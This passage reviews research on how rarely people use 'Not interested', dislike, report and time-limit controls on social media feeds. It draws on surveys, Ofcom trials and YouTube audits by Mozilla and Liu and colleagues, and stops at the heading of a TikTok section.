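Half an hour a month pressing buttons is not much for someone who watches 239 videos a day. If only a small share of videos is unwanted, the time it takes seems a poor explanation for why people flag so little.

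Judging the videos takes more effort than pressing the button. To flag the right 371, the viewer has to consider all 7,417, which would add just over two hours at one second each. She already decides whether to keep watching each video, but that is a different decision from whether she wants to see more like it. She may want to finish a video about a celebrity's divorce and also want to see fewer of them, or she may skip a recipe because she has just eaten. To use the button well, she has to ask herself 239 times a day what she wants from the feed in future, and most people open the app to stop making decisions for a while. Sterz and colleagues' point that oversight fails when the work is too dull to hold a normal person's attention applies to her, even though each press is easy.

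She could reasonably flag only the worst video of the day instead of every unwanted one. That would come to about 31 flags a month, four times as many as the user at 0.1%, and the extra effort would be trivial. Whether those flags would do any good depends on what the company's software learned from them. The more it learned from each one, the less it would matter that she had let the other unwanted videos pass.

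A user might flag nothing because they are happy with nearly everything, have never heard of the buttons or have given up on them. The calculation gives the same result in all three cases.

### Who knows the buttons exist

Many people are in the second group, according to Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 300 American adults who had used YouTube. They showed screenshots of four buttons and asked, for each one, whether people had known of it, whether they had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and how well it had worked on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 274 people who passed three attention checks, left out "not sure" answers, and reweighted the rest by age and gender to resemble adult YouTube users in the US.

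| Button | Had known of it | Had used it, among those who knew | Rated effect, among those who had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.42 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.10 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.76 |
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.52 |

About 44% had not known that "Not interested" existed. The second column covers only people who had also received unwanted recommendations, and Liu and colleagues describe those who knew of "Not interested" as using it often. But the question was whether they had used it to deal with unwanted recommendations, so a single press years earlier counts as much as daily use. The 83% figure can therefore be compatible with intervention rates of one in a thousand.

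Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate of how many people who meet unwanted videos have ever used each button: 46% for "Not interested", 35% for dislike and 28% for each of the others. This assumes that people who had met unwanted videos knew the buttons as well as everyone else did. Nearly everybody knew of the dislike button, but most of them had not used it against unwanted recommendations, and those who had gave it the lowest rating. People seem to choose among the buttons they know according to what they expect from them, so publicity alone would not get every button used.

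The margins of error are wide, at around 7 percentage points for awareness of "Not interested" and 8 for its use. People who take paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with websites than the average YouTube viewer, so the true share who know of each button is probably lower than the survey figures.

A further weakness of asking people whether they know of a setting is that they may say yes to be agreeable or because it sounds plausible. To get around this, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, included settings that did not exist. In August 2019 they gave people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, a list of 35 possible Facebook feed settings, of which 24 were real. The 75 participants whose answers were usable got 23 right on average, one fewer than they would have got by answering "exists"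 every time.

The researchers therefore used a statistic that scores both guessing and repeating one answer as zero. On that measure, 38 of the 75 participants (51%) did no better than chance. Some believed that nearly every setting existed, while others believed that hardly any did. Those who spent more time on Facebook, or had worked in a job that involved it, were more confident but no more accurate.

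Hsu and colleagues then watched another 36 people look for settings on their own Facebook accounts. The six tasks, such as turning off birthday notifications or making a friend's posts more prominent, each had a time limit of one to three minutes. Everyone struggled to find at least one setting. People looked for the birthday setting on the Events page because they thought of birthdays as events, but it wasn't there. When asked to delete their account permanently, ten people chose the option that only deactivates it.

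When the researchers led 35 of these participants through the settings one by one, 33 changed at least one. This is the best evidence that people leave controls alone partly because they never come across them, but it probably overstates how many would change a setting without a researcher asking about each one. It also covers only lasting settings. The researchers did not ask whether people wanted to use buttons such as "Hide post", because the answer would depend on the post. Only about 20% of participants changed anything on Facebook's then-new notifications page, which had more settings than the old one, while all 13 who saw the old page changed something.

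People most often left a setting alone because they had no preference. Critics of low usage sometimes forget that this is a good reason.

Controls can be hard to find on YouTube as well as on Facebook. Superbloom's *Dark Patterns in User Controls* reports that a design organisation that worked with Mozilla mapped YouTube's controls from a new account in 2020 and found a maze of loops and dead ends. This finding came out of a campaign critical of YouTube, and the menus have changed since, so it is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

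Most people don't use even the controls that they need to set only once. *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds*, which the Behavioural Insights Team wrote with the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 26% of people say they use the setting that reduces sensitive content on social media. A similar share of adults, 27%, say they have recently come across potentially harmful content there, though they may not be the same people. This setting doesn't require people to judge individual videos, so the effort of doing so can't be the only reason for low use. The Behavioural Insights Team says that lack of awareness is one of the problems, and that complicated layouts, technical jargon and unsuitable defaults may also put people off.

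All of these surveys also depend on memory. During the tour of Facebook settings, one participant told Hsu and colleagues that he or she refused to unfollow people, then found several names on the unfollow list. Another was surprised to learn that they had unfollowed their own mother. Unfollowing someone is more memorable than pressing "Not interested" on a video. If people forget whom they unfollowed, their recollections of pressing "Not interested" deserve little trust, and surveys could overstate or understate how often they do it.

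### Swiping past, searching and staying away

People who know about the buttons often prefer to object in other ways. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people between December 2022 and April 2023. Of these, 21 had marked something "Not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to influence the feed, and 19 had started new searches for the same reason. Only three had reported a post or user, and two had blocked someone.

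One participant told Li and colleagues that they swiped because it was the quickest way to deal with a video, and that the platform learned from it. Others thought the button was too strong. One thought some dull posts were "facets of the real world" that shouldn't be marked. Another worried that if many people marked a post, it might not reach those who needed it, so she swiped past instead.

She didn't press the button because she was thinking about other people's feeds, which is the kind of concern that oversight calls for. If the company had explained whether pressing it affects other people's feeds, that would have helped her decide, whatever the answer was.

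Participants reported or blocked only when something provoked a strong reaction, such as an offensive post. Report buttons are intended for roughly that purpose, so a low number of reports doesn't by itself show that people are neglecting the buttons. To find out, researchers would have to compare the number of reports with the number of rule-breaking items people saw.

Interview participants also described pauses, mostly improvised ones. Twelve had stopped using an app or moved to another one when the feed grew repetitive or no longer suited them. One had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and then got a flood of videos about AI. He stayed away for a while and saw fewer of them when he came back. Another described such a break as letting the system "cool down".

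Three participants had turned off personalisation on Xiaohongshu to protect their privacy or avoid becoming addicted. All three turned it back on because the unpersonalised feed was much less relevant. One of them had used the app far less in the meantime, which could count as success if he wanted to avoid addiction, but it was also why he turned personalisation back on. Three people are far too few to show how common this is, but their experience suggests that the number of users who ever turn personalisation off would overstate the number who keep it off.

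The sample limits how far these counts generalize. Twenty-five of the 34 participants were aged 18 to 25, the researchers found some of them through other participants, and people who agree to talk for an hour about recommendations have probably thought about them more than most. The counts also don't measure how often participants did any of these things.

Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, found similar habits among 40 people recruited on Reddit, who used services such as Amazon, YouTube, Netflix and Spotify. Participants changed their ordinary behaviour to get the recommendations they wanted. Most described recommender systems as useful and convenient, although they complained about advertisements and irrelevant suggestions. Some people must therefore leave the buttons unpressed simply because they are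 content. However, participants estimated that they spent nearly five hours a day with recommenders, and people who dislike such services presumably spend less time on them.

Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* has the most detailed list of workarounds. From December 2021 to April 2022, it surveyed 2,757 people who had installed RegretsReporter, Mozilla's browser extension for studying YouTube, and asked them to describe a time they had tried to control their recommendations. Of those who had taken some step, 78.3% mentioned YouTube's own feedback tools or settings. Other tactics, often combined with these, included avoiding or ignoring certain videos (224 mentions), using the search bar (184), opening a separate account (73) and private browsing (43). One interviewee used to log out of YouTube to watch Super Bowl commercials, and sometimes switched to a different device.

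Some respondents avoided videos they wanted to see because they expected many similar ones to be recommended afterwards. Steering recommendations this way, instead of with the buttons, meant missing those videos, and it left no record that a company could recognise as an objection.

Mozilla warns that its volunteers do not represent YouTube viewers and that many probably wanted to express their feelings about the platform, so the 78.3% should not be read as a usage rate among viewers. By contrast, Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works*, an older survey of adult users in the US, found that notable shares of them had never actively tried to influence their feed and felt that ordinary users had little control over it.

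### Whether users think the buttons work

In Mozilla's survey, 39.3% of the people who had used YouTube's controls felt that their recommendations had not changed as a result. Another 27.6% felt that they had, and 23.0% reported mixed results. These figures exclude 596 responses that did not mention the controls. Of the people who reported mixed results, 23.7% said unwanted videos went away at first but gradually returned, 12.3% said blocking a channel worked but similar videos appeared from other channels, and 9.3% said their feed improved only after long and repeated effort.

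Liu and colleagues found less negative views than Mozilla did, with an average rating of 3.42 out of 5 for "Not interested". The difference in samples could explain much of this, since Mozilla's respondents had installed a tool called RegretsReporter, while Liu's had signed up for paid surveys. The surveys also collected answers differently. Mozilla sorted free-text answers into categories, while Liu's survey asked for a number, so a person who thinks a button works a little might give it a 3 in Liu's survey and be put in the mixed group in Mozilla's.

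Both results are based on users' impressions, and users have trouble forming accurate ones. "Don't recommend channel" got the highest rating in the survey, at 4.10, but "Not interested" removed more unwanted videos when the same researchers tested both buttons on YouTube. Users probably rated the channel button highly because they can more easily notice whether a channel has gone than whether a topic has become a little rarer.

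Surveys may also exaggerate how well the buttons work, because of a placebo effect. In the experiments described in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect, which makes it less likely that surveys exaggerate greatly.

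The 2018 study also found that when a feed did not behave as people expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the controls had been working at random. This is close to the gap in responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to rule out. Some of Mozilla's respondents also blamed themselves, thinking they had ruined their recommendations by accidentally clicking on a clickbait video.

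Others conclude that the controls do little and stop trying. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025) cites earlier research in which users' sense of agency stayed low because they could not tell whether their strategies worked. It also lists getting people to use controls at all among the difficulties for designers. One participant in Li and colleagues' interviews used "Not interested" less after finding that it removed closely related posts while somewhat related ones kept coming. She also suspected that the platform adjusted gradually and needed repeated feedback. If she was right, she was giving up too early, and she had no way to learn this from the screen. Companies therefore shouldn't take a low intervention rate as a sign that people are content with their feeds, because people also stop using a button when they see little effect.

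## Experiments on attention, button placement and forced pauses

Usage logs and surveys don't make clear why people press the buttons so rarely. Experimenters can test possible reasons by changing one feature of an app for some people but not others and comparing what the two groups do. Outside researchers usually cannot redesign TikTok or YouTube, so they build imitation apps or install software on volunteers' phones.

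### Absorbed viewers and rare targets

People can object to a video only if they are paying enough attention to notice that they object. In *I Don't Even Remember What I Read*, Baughan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied what they call normative dissociation, a state in which people become so absorbed that they are less self-aware and feel less in control of what they are doing. They gave 43 people in the United States Chirp, an alternative app for reading Twitter. Over four weeks, each participant tried four changes to the app's design in turn and answered short surveys in the app. The researchers interviewed 11 of the participants afterwards.

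Nearly half of the participants dissociated while using Chirp, according to the team's own summary in The Conversation, *Why it’s important to think about social media use as a form*. Many were disappointed afterwards and wished they had spent the time on something else, but some found the time meaningful because they were connecting with real people.

One design change was a dialog box that asked users every 20 minutes whether they wanted to continue. Another divided the reading into lists that each ended with a message saying the reader was all caught up. Participants generally liked the changes, according to the University of Washington's *People enter a dissociative state when using social media* (2022). One interviewee felt safer using the app with these changes because a list took only a few minutes to finish and gave a natural place to stop. An endless video feed has no such place.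 However, the study relied on what 43 volunteers said about their own state of mind, and it did not test whether absorbed readers overlook posts they would otherwise object to.

A stricter design requires people to react to every post. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) tested such an interface with 30 participants, who reported remembering more of what they saw. The effect was large (a rank-biserial correlation of 0.72, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum). Most participants thought the interface improved attention and memory, but they were much less willing to use it. One man disliked it because he was a "lurker" who preferred to stay unseen. Compulsory reactions would maximize the intervention rate, but people would probably leave for an app without them.

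In *Am I in Control*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) ran into a similar problem when they changed the TikTok feed to strengthen users' sense of agency. Participants liked a feed divided into pages best, but its measured effects were subtler.

Psychologists who study vigilance have long tested why people miss things in a steady stream of information. In a typical experiment, someone watches a display for an hour or more and presses a key at an occasional signal, such as a clock hand that jumps twice as far as usual. People miss more signals as the session goes on, and this decline often appears within the first half hour. They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as when searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons. After many harmless bags, they search each new one less thoroughly and want stronger evidence before they raise the alarm.

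Feeds have both features, since sessions can be long and most videos are unobjectionable. But the comparison is loose, because a luggage screener has one task and knows what she is looking for, while a viewer has no task and may not decide what she objects to until she sees it. A video also fills the viewer's screen until she swipes, so she is unlikely to miss it. She is more likely to watch it without considering whether she wants more like it, or to think it isn't bad enough to act on. Researchers could test directly whether people report less as a session goes on by placing the same rule-breaking video near the start of some people's sessions and near the end of others', then comparing how many in each group report it.

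### Making the report button visible

In a trial for Ofcom, most people who were unhappy with a harmful video noticed it enough to react, but did not report it. In *Ofcom online trials*, Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues (2022) recruited 2,400 British adults who used video-sharing services and showed each of them six videos on a mock platform. Three were neutral: a pancake recipe, a rocket booster landing and a piece on celebrity breakups. The other three were legal but potentially harmful: misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines, a fight on the London Underground that followed racist abuse, and a cleric's homophobic claim about music.

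The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups of about 600. The first group had the usual design, with the report option behind a three-dot menu. The second saw a report flag next to the like and share buttons. In the third, people who disliked or commented on a video also got a message asking whether they wanted to report it. The fourth group had the flag and the message, plus a shorter, simpler list of reasons for reporting.

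| Design | Reported at least one harmful video | Reported all three | Reports of neutral videos | Reported a further video correctly when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report option in a menu | 2% | 1% | 2 | 12% |
| Visible flag | 6% | 1% | 2 | 19% |
| Flag and prompt | 22% | 4% | 2 | 22% |
| Flag, prompt and simpler reasons | 21% | 5% | 12 | 48% |

Before the trial began, every participant saw a labelled picture of the interface and could practise reporting on a training video, so lack of awareness cannot explain the 2%. Lack of attention is not a good explanation either, because between 23% and 27% of participants disliked each harmful video. Disliking a video isn't the same as thinking that the platform should act on it, but many people did report when prompted directly. In the group with the flag and the prompt, participants reported the harmful videos in roughly 12% of showings, about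 half the rate of dislikes.

With the menu, the flag, or the flag and prompt, everyone who started to report a harmful video finished the report. The difficulty was getting people to start, even though the median participant agreed after the trial that they would report potentially harmful videos in future.

These gains may not fully carry over to a real feed. Ofcom's *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023) warns that participants may have reported content because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. A prompt may also lose its effect when people see it repeatedly, and unlike a flag, it interrupts them.

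Another difficulty is that the prompt needs a trigger, and users may rarely press dislike. In the trial, about a quarter of participants disliked any given harmful video, but on VK, the Russian network, the average user pressed dislike 1.2 times in six months. At that rate, a prompt tied to the dislike button would hardly annoy anyone, but it would produce few reports. Removing the button, as YouTube did on Shorts, leaves even fewer occasions for such a prompt.

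Placement seems to matter for negative-feedback controls as well. Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025) describes a trial with 2,403 British children aged 13 to 17, who scrolled through eight harmless videos on another mock platform. In the trial, 29% of them pressed a visible thumbs-down (dislike) button at least once, while 5% used "Not interested", which was behind a three-dot menu. The researchers did not vary the position of either button, so some of the gap may come from what the buttons mean to children. But if anything, "Not interested" suited the purpose of asking for fewer videos on a topic better, since 48% of the children said they would press it for that, against 42% for dislike.

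### Whether the extra reports were accurate

More reports help moderators only if enough of them are accurate. In the reporting trial, each group saw neutral videos about 1,800 times, so even the 12 mistaken reports in the fourth group amounted to fewer than 1 in 100 showings. Ofcom concludes that the increase in reporting did not reduce accuracy. Ratajczak and colleagues are more careful and say there were too few mistaken reports to compare the groups, which seems right. The trial shows that mistaken reports of neutral videos were rare under every design, but not whether the prompt made them more or less common.

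The trial was also an easy test, because few people would mistake a pancake recipe for harmful content, and none of the videos was infuriating but within the rules, such as a rude political speech. A prompt that follows a dislike would be most likely to produce mistaken reports with videos like that. In Ofcom's trial with children, 39% said they would dislike a video if they disagreed with what someone said in it. On a real platform, a prompt would therefore invite many people to report opinions they merely disagreed with, and some presumably would.

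The trial also measured accuracy in a second sense, whether people chose a suitable category for the problem. Ratajczak and colleagues showed everyone a further video, of children fighting, and asked them to report it. The last column of the table gives the share who submitted a report in a suitable category, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. With the usual menu, only 12% did so. Simplifying the list of reasons raised the share from 22% to 48%.

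The simpler list did not lead more people to start a report. The prompt seems to do that, while the plain categories help people say what is wrong. A company that copied only the prompt would receive many more reports, but many would be in the wrong category.

### Who chooses the setting

Unlike reports and dislikes, which respond to single videos, a setting can filter a whole feed, and companies usually have to choose its default. In *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice*, Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues (2025) tested how much the default matters. They asked 3,500 British adults to sign up to a mock social network and choose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content".

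When the researchers preselected neither option, 24% of people chose the reduced setting. The figure fell to 15% when they preselected "All content types" and rose to 29% when they put examples of sensitive content on the page. Without those examples on the page, people could read them by clicking "Learn more", and only five people in the control group did. The researchers also tried a short tutorial, but 73% of those who could skip it did so. (The comparisons of first choices were exploratory, so the exact sizes deserve some caution.)

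Participants then scrolled through 24 posts, which included 12 sensitive posts for those on "All content types" and two for those on the reduced setting. Afterwards they could keep their setting or change it with one click. In the control group 87% kept their first choice, and the default group did not differ significantly. If the default had pushed people into a setting they did not want, more of them should have switched.

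Inertia or weak preferences could explain the default's effect. Shakhina and colleagues suggest that some users have no strong preference between the two settings and would rather hide individual posts. Some participants did have a reason to change, as 43% of the 320 who switched to the reduced setting said they had seen something that upset them. The default may not have done much harm to any one person, but whoever sets it still decides what roughly one user in ten will see, without overruling anyone.

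Defaults can also increase the use of protective settings. In the trial with children, Ofcom offered a choice between "Show all content types" and "Don't recommend harmful content". When "Don't recommend harmful content" was listed first but not preselected, 54% chose it. Preselecting it raised that to 69%. With an added message that harmful content would still be available elsewhere on the platform, the figure was 63%, and boys appeared to account for the drop.

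The children did not always recognise the default's influence. The rise from 54% to 69% suggests that, of those who ended up with the preselected option, more than a fifth would otherwise have chosen differently, but only 14% named the preselection as a reason.

### Feeling in control

In Ofcom's trial, the default changed what 15 in every 100 children chose but did not change their sense of control. Between 93% and 95% of the children agreed that the page made them feel in control, whichever version they saw.

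*The Illusion of Control* (2018) found that a placebo slider, which only shuffled the feed, raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. If that result held generally, a company could improve its satisfaction scores by adding a slider that gives users no real control.

Hsu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 762 American adults from a panel designed to represent the population. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that only shuffled them, and others had either no setting or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Average satisfaction differed by at most 0.13 points between any two groups on the same 7-point scale. Follow-up experiments closer to the original design, with 123 regular Twitter users, also found a small effect.

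One reason for the small averages is that only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it. Those who did were slightly more satisfied. The researchers estimate that using the placebo slider raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Having an unused setting on the screen made no clear difference. This fits the researchers' explanation that people who expect a control to improve the feed tend to use it and then judge the results favorably.

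The newer study gives a better estimate of the placebo effect because its sample was larger and more representative and it could separate several explanations. Its results suggest that platforms have less to gain from deceiving users with placebo controls. But satisfaction is still poor evidence that a control works, since the working slider barely raised it either. Using a popularity filter for a minute is a weak treatment, and a control that people valued more might have a clear effect. Still, if satisfaction scores are nearly the same for a working control, a fake one and no control, a regulator cannot use them to determine which a platform has installed.

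A placebo slider is a pseudo-option in Sterz and colleagues' sense. It also damages the user's epistemic access, because it leads her to believe she has already dealt with the problem, while a user with no slider at least knows she has none.

### Time limits and delays

Pause controls are easier to test than feed settings, because researchers can count the minutes people spend. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. All of them installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that measured their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits for individual apps, which took effect the next day. When someone reached an app's limit, Phone Dashboard closed that app.

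Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group set one. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media than the control group, a reduction of about 16%. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. People rarely pay to restrict their own options, so their willingness to do so is good evidence that they expected to have trouble stopping.

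Allcott and colleagues also offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their social media use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their use was habit.

Some participants could override their limits immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and another group could not override them at all. A delay could help because temptation may fade quickly. Someone deciding whether to watch videos in five minutes is more likely to choose what she would want on reflection than someone deciding whether to watch one now. Apps such as One Sec apply the same idea by imposing a short wait before another app opens. People who regret setting a limit with no exceptions may abandon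 the tool. Allcott and colleagues regard the right amount of friction as an open question.

Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let people override a limit immediately. Most participants in the experiment could not do that, so the 16% reduction is poor evidence for prompts that people can dismiss with one tap and better evidence for limits they set in advance.

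With a limit, people don't have to keep track of time, which is difficult while scrolling. One participant in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, said, "my sense of time goes completely blank." Another opened an app to read a friend's message and then scrolled for a few hours.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of a limit that a company simply adds to a menu. Its surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their own idea of sensible use, and the researchers say the tool would probably have had a smaller effect without this help. The volunteers came from Facebook advertisements and were not representative of American adults, though reweighting the sample to match the population increased the estimated role of self-control problems. The trial also predates much of the growth of short videos, which could make limits more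 useful now or harder to keep.

A compulsory pause for everyone would interrupt many people who were doing what they wanted. About 42% of participants did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control accounted for an average of 48 minutes of social media use a day, but for less than 10 minutes among 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes among 13%. They therefore favour tools that let people choose how much help they get. However, participants consistently underestimated their future use, and people who expect to stop soon see no reason to set a limit.

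Phone Dashboard worked outside the social media apps, and the experiment measured minutes of use, not what the feeds contained, so none of these figures describes a change in recommendations. Suppose a viewer sees 239 videos a day, the average among Kuaishou users who had flagged something, and 5% of the videos, about 12, are unwanted. If a time limit cuts her viewing by 16% and the feed stays the same, she sees about 201 videos, of which about 10 are unwanted. She avoids two unwanted videos and about 36 that she did not mind, but the share of unwanted videos is still 5%.

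Her shorter sessions might change the feed indirectly, because the system would have less watch time to learn from. It is hard to guess whether that would improve her recommendations or just make them less precise. Researchers could find out by comparing matched accounts with and without a time limit.

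## Tests of whether feeds obey the buttons

Researchers have compared matched accounts and randomly assigned groups to test whether negative-feedback buttons change a live feed. In these tests, called algorithm audits, they give the system known inputs, record what it recommends, and draw conclusions about software they cannot inspect. Two audits tested the buttons on YouTube in 2021 and 2022, and a third, published in 2026, tested them on TikTok. The YouTube results seem to disagree. Pressing "Not interested" removed 11% of unwanted recommendations in one audit and 88% in the other.

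### Volunteers on YouTube, 2021–2022

In *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla study, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls on real people. Volunteers installed the RegretsReporter extension, which randomly assigned them to six groups. For five of the groups, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to the video player and to each recommendation. In four of these, the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth, a control group, the button sent nothing. The sixth group never saw the button.

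Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 2 December 2021 to 26 June 2022. After excluding bots and some very unusual users, the researchers had 22,722 participants, who received about 568 million recommendations. Of these participants, 6,147 used the new button to reject a total of 30,314 videos, or about five each.

To measure the effect, the researchers paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. If the two videos were too similar under Mozilla's policy, they counted the pair as a "bad recommendation". Suppose someone rejects a video that is sceptical of vaccines, and YouTube then recommends a cat video, a music video and another vaccine-sceptical video. That makes three pairs, one of them bad. The bad recommendation rate is the share of a group's pairs that are bad, and the headline figures compare it with the rate in the control group:

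share prevented = 1 − (rate in the group ÷ rate in the control group)

Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 pairs by hand and called 22% of them bad. They started with random pairs, but mostly judged pairs that the researchers had chosen to cover a wide range of predicted risk, so bad pairs were far more common among these than in ordinary use. The headline figures come from the high-risk pairs. Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022) gives the underlying rates of bad pairs: 39% in the control group, 22% for "Don't recommend channel", 28% for removal from history, and 35% for both dislike and "Not interested". (Tubefilter calls the 39% a share of participants, but it is a share of pairs.) These rates correspond to the reductions listed in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, the report's summary page: 43% for "Don't recommend channel",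 29% for removal from history, 12% for dislike and 11% for "Not interested".

Bad recommendations are much rarer among all pairs. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter on the experiment, estimates their rate in the control group at 2.3%, using a model that the researchers trained on the assistants' judgements and applied to about 163 million pairs. If the buttons had the same proportional effect on all pairs, "Not interested" would cut bad recommendations from 23 in every 1,000 to about 20, and "Don't recommend channel" would cut them to about 13. Hardly anyone would notice the first change while scrolling, which may be one reason so many people in Mozilla's survey said that the controls had done nothing.

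Mozilla illustrates the problem with one participant's feed. On 8 December 2021, the participant removed from their history a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with similar titles, about people who had swallowed lava lamps, glow sticks or silica gel. It also recommended the cookie-dough video again. This example comes from one person in one group, and there is no matching feed to show what YouTube would have recommended without the button.

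The effect of the buttons didn't change significantly with time. The averages suggest that it was small from the start, although participants had complained that their feedback soon stopped working. Bad recommendations became rarer in every group over the weeks, perhaps because popular videos change and because YouTube may gradually lower its estimate of an interest when the user stops acting on it.

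Random assignment makes these comparisons fair even though the volunteers were not typical YouTube viewers. But the comparisons may understate the buttons' effect, because participants could still use YouTube's own controls. Those who never saw the new button used these controls often, giving 37 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched. If people in the control group did the same, their bad recommendation rate was lower than it would have been without feedback, which makes every button look weaker. Liu and colleagues raise this problem and also note that participants may have kept watching videos like those they had rejected. Both habits should be about equally common in all groups, so they are unlikely to create a false effect, but they can hide part of a real one.

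### YouTube's objection

YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since doing so could create echo chambers, according to The Independent's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say*. The company said Mozilla had failed to account for how YouTube's systems work. A spokesperson added that viewers could block a video or channel from future recommendations, as infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022) reports.

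It is reasonable to object to this outcome measure, because rejecting a video doesn't show what the participant disliked about it. In one of Mozilla's examples of a bad recommendation, a participant rejected a Fox News clip called "Tucker: Justin Trudeau is attacking human rights", and YouTube then recommended a clip from the same host about transgender people. The participant may have been objecting to the host, the channel, the politics or only the claim about Trudeau. If it was only the claim, the second clip was not clearly unwanted. Ricks and McCrosky accept that it is unclear whether one press should suppress every future recommendation on a topic. YouTube's help page offered only "several ways to influence these recommendations", as quoted by Lodewick (2022) in *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want*, and an 11% reduction in bad recommendations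 just about fits that description.

The objection about similarity between videos doesn't apply to "Don't recommend channel", because YouTube had said that viewers could block a channel, and this is the button for doing so. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. Among people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel", the figure was about 0.1%, so roughly a quarter of the unwanted channel's recommendations still got through. The pattern was the same in the first week alone. The researchers could not rule out that some participants had searched for the channel and watched it again, though they doubted that this explained every case.

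An audit can also test an implication of the objection. If YouTube's controls act on single videos and channels but not on topics, repeatedly pressing "Not interested" on videos about a topic should do little to change how often YouTube recommends the topic overall.

### Sock-puppet accounts on YouTube, 2022

Liu and colleagues tested this in August 2022 with 140 sock-puppet accounts, 139 of which completed the test. Each account first watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, from channels on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (active criticism of religion by atheists), the American political left or the American political right. The researchers then tried to get rid of the topic by having the account repeat one action 40 times.

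Some accounts clicked "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on the first homepage video from one of the topic's channels. If there was none, they only refreshed the page, so they may have clicked the button fewer than 40 times. Others disliked videos they had watched, deleted them from the history, or opened recommended videos and disliked those. Another group watched politically neutral news, and a control group only refreshed the homepage. Five accounts tried each action on each topic. The researchers gave every group the same five lists of videos to watch and ran all the accounts for a topic at the same time, so that differences between the groups would come mainly from the actions.

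The outcome was the topic's share of the top ten recommendations. Watching 40 videos raised that share on the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%, depending on the topic. "Not interested" then cut it from 18% to zero for the alt-right, from 42% to 2% for antitheism, from 28% to 10% for the political left and from 26% to 2% for the political right. The 88% is the average of these four proportional falls.

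The table compares the results with Mozilla's. Liu and colleagues found no significant change in the recommendations beside a playing video for any action, so the last column is mostly noise.

| Control | Fall in Mozilla's test | Fall on the homepage, Liu and colleagues | Change beside a playing video, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% | 9% fall |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% | 2% fall |
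| Remove from history | 29% | 77% | 20% fall |
| Dislike a watched video | 12% (any video) | 45% | 24% rise |
| Dislike a recommended video | as above | 30% | 17% fall |

YouTube's system inferred interests broader than single channels. After the accounts had watched left-wing videos, 26% of their homepage recommendations came from left-wing channels they had never watched, and only 2% from those they had. Pressing "Not interested" repeatedly also reduced recommendations from related channels on which the account had never clicked anything, so it came close to filtering out a topic.

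The "Don't recommend channel" button mostly did what its name suggests. After an account rejected channels, they made up at most 2% of its homepage, and nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels.

As well as the homepage, Liu and colleagues measured the recommendations beside a video. They loaded the same on-topic video before and after clicking the buttons, and the topic's share of the recommendations hardly changed. They compare this with an earlier audit by Tomlein and colleagues, in which recommendations beside a video did improve. But Tomlein and colleagues took their first measurement beside a video promoting a conspiracy theory and their second beside one debunking it. The video being watched therefore seems to affect recommendations more than earlier feedback does. This makes sense when a viewer has chosen the video, but less so when she opened it by mistake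 or in a weak moment. Liu and colleagues advise people who want to be rid of a topic to stop watching videos about it.

The 88% figure may not hold for an ordinary viewer. Each percentage for a single action and topic is based on about 50 recommendations, so one video accounts for about 2%. The researchers classified whole channels, not individual videos, and two raters agreed less about the alt-right than about the other topics. The average run lasted less than six hours, including the watching, and the researchers took the last measurement right after the clicking, so they did not test whether the topic returned later.

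### Copied accounts on TikTok, 2026

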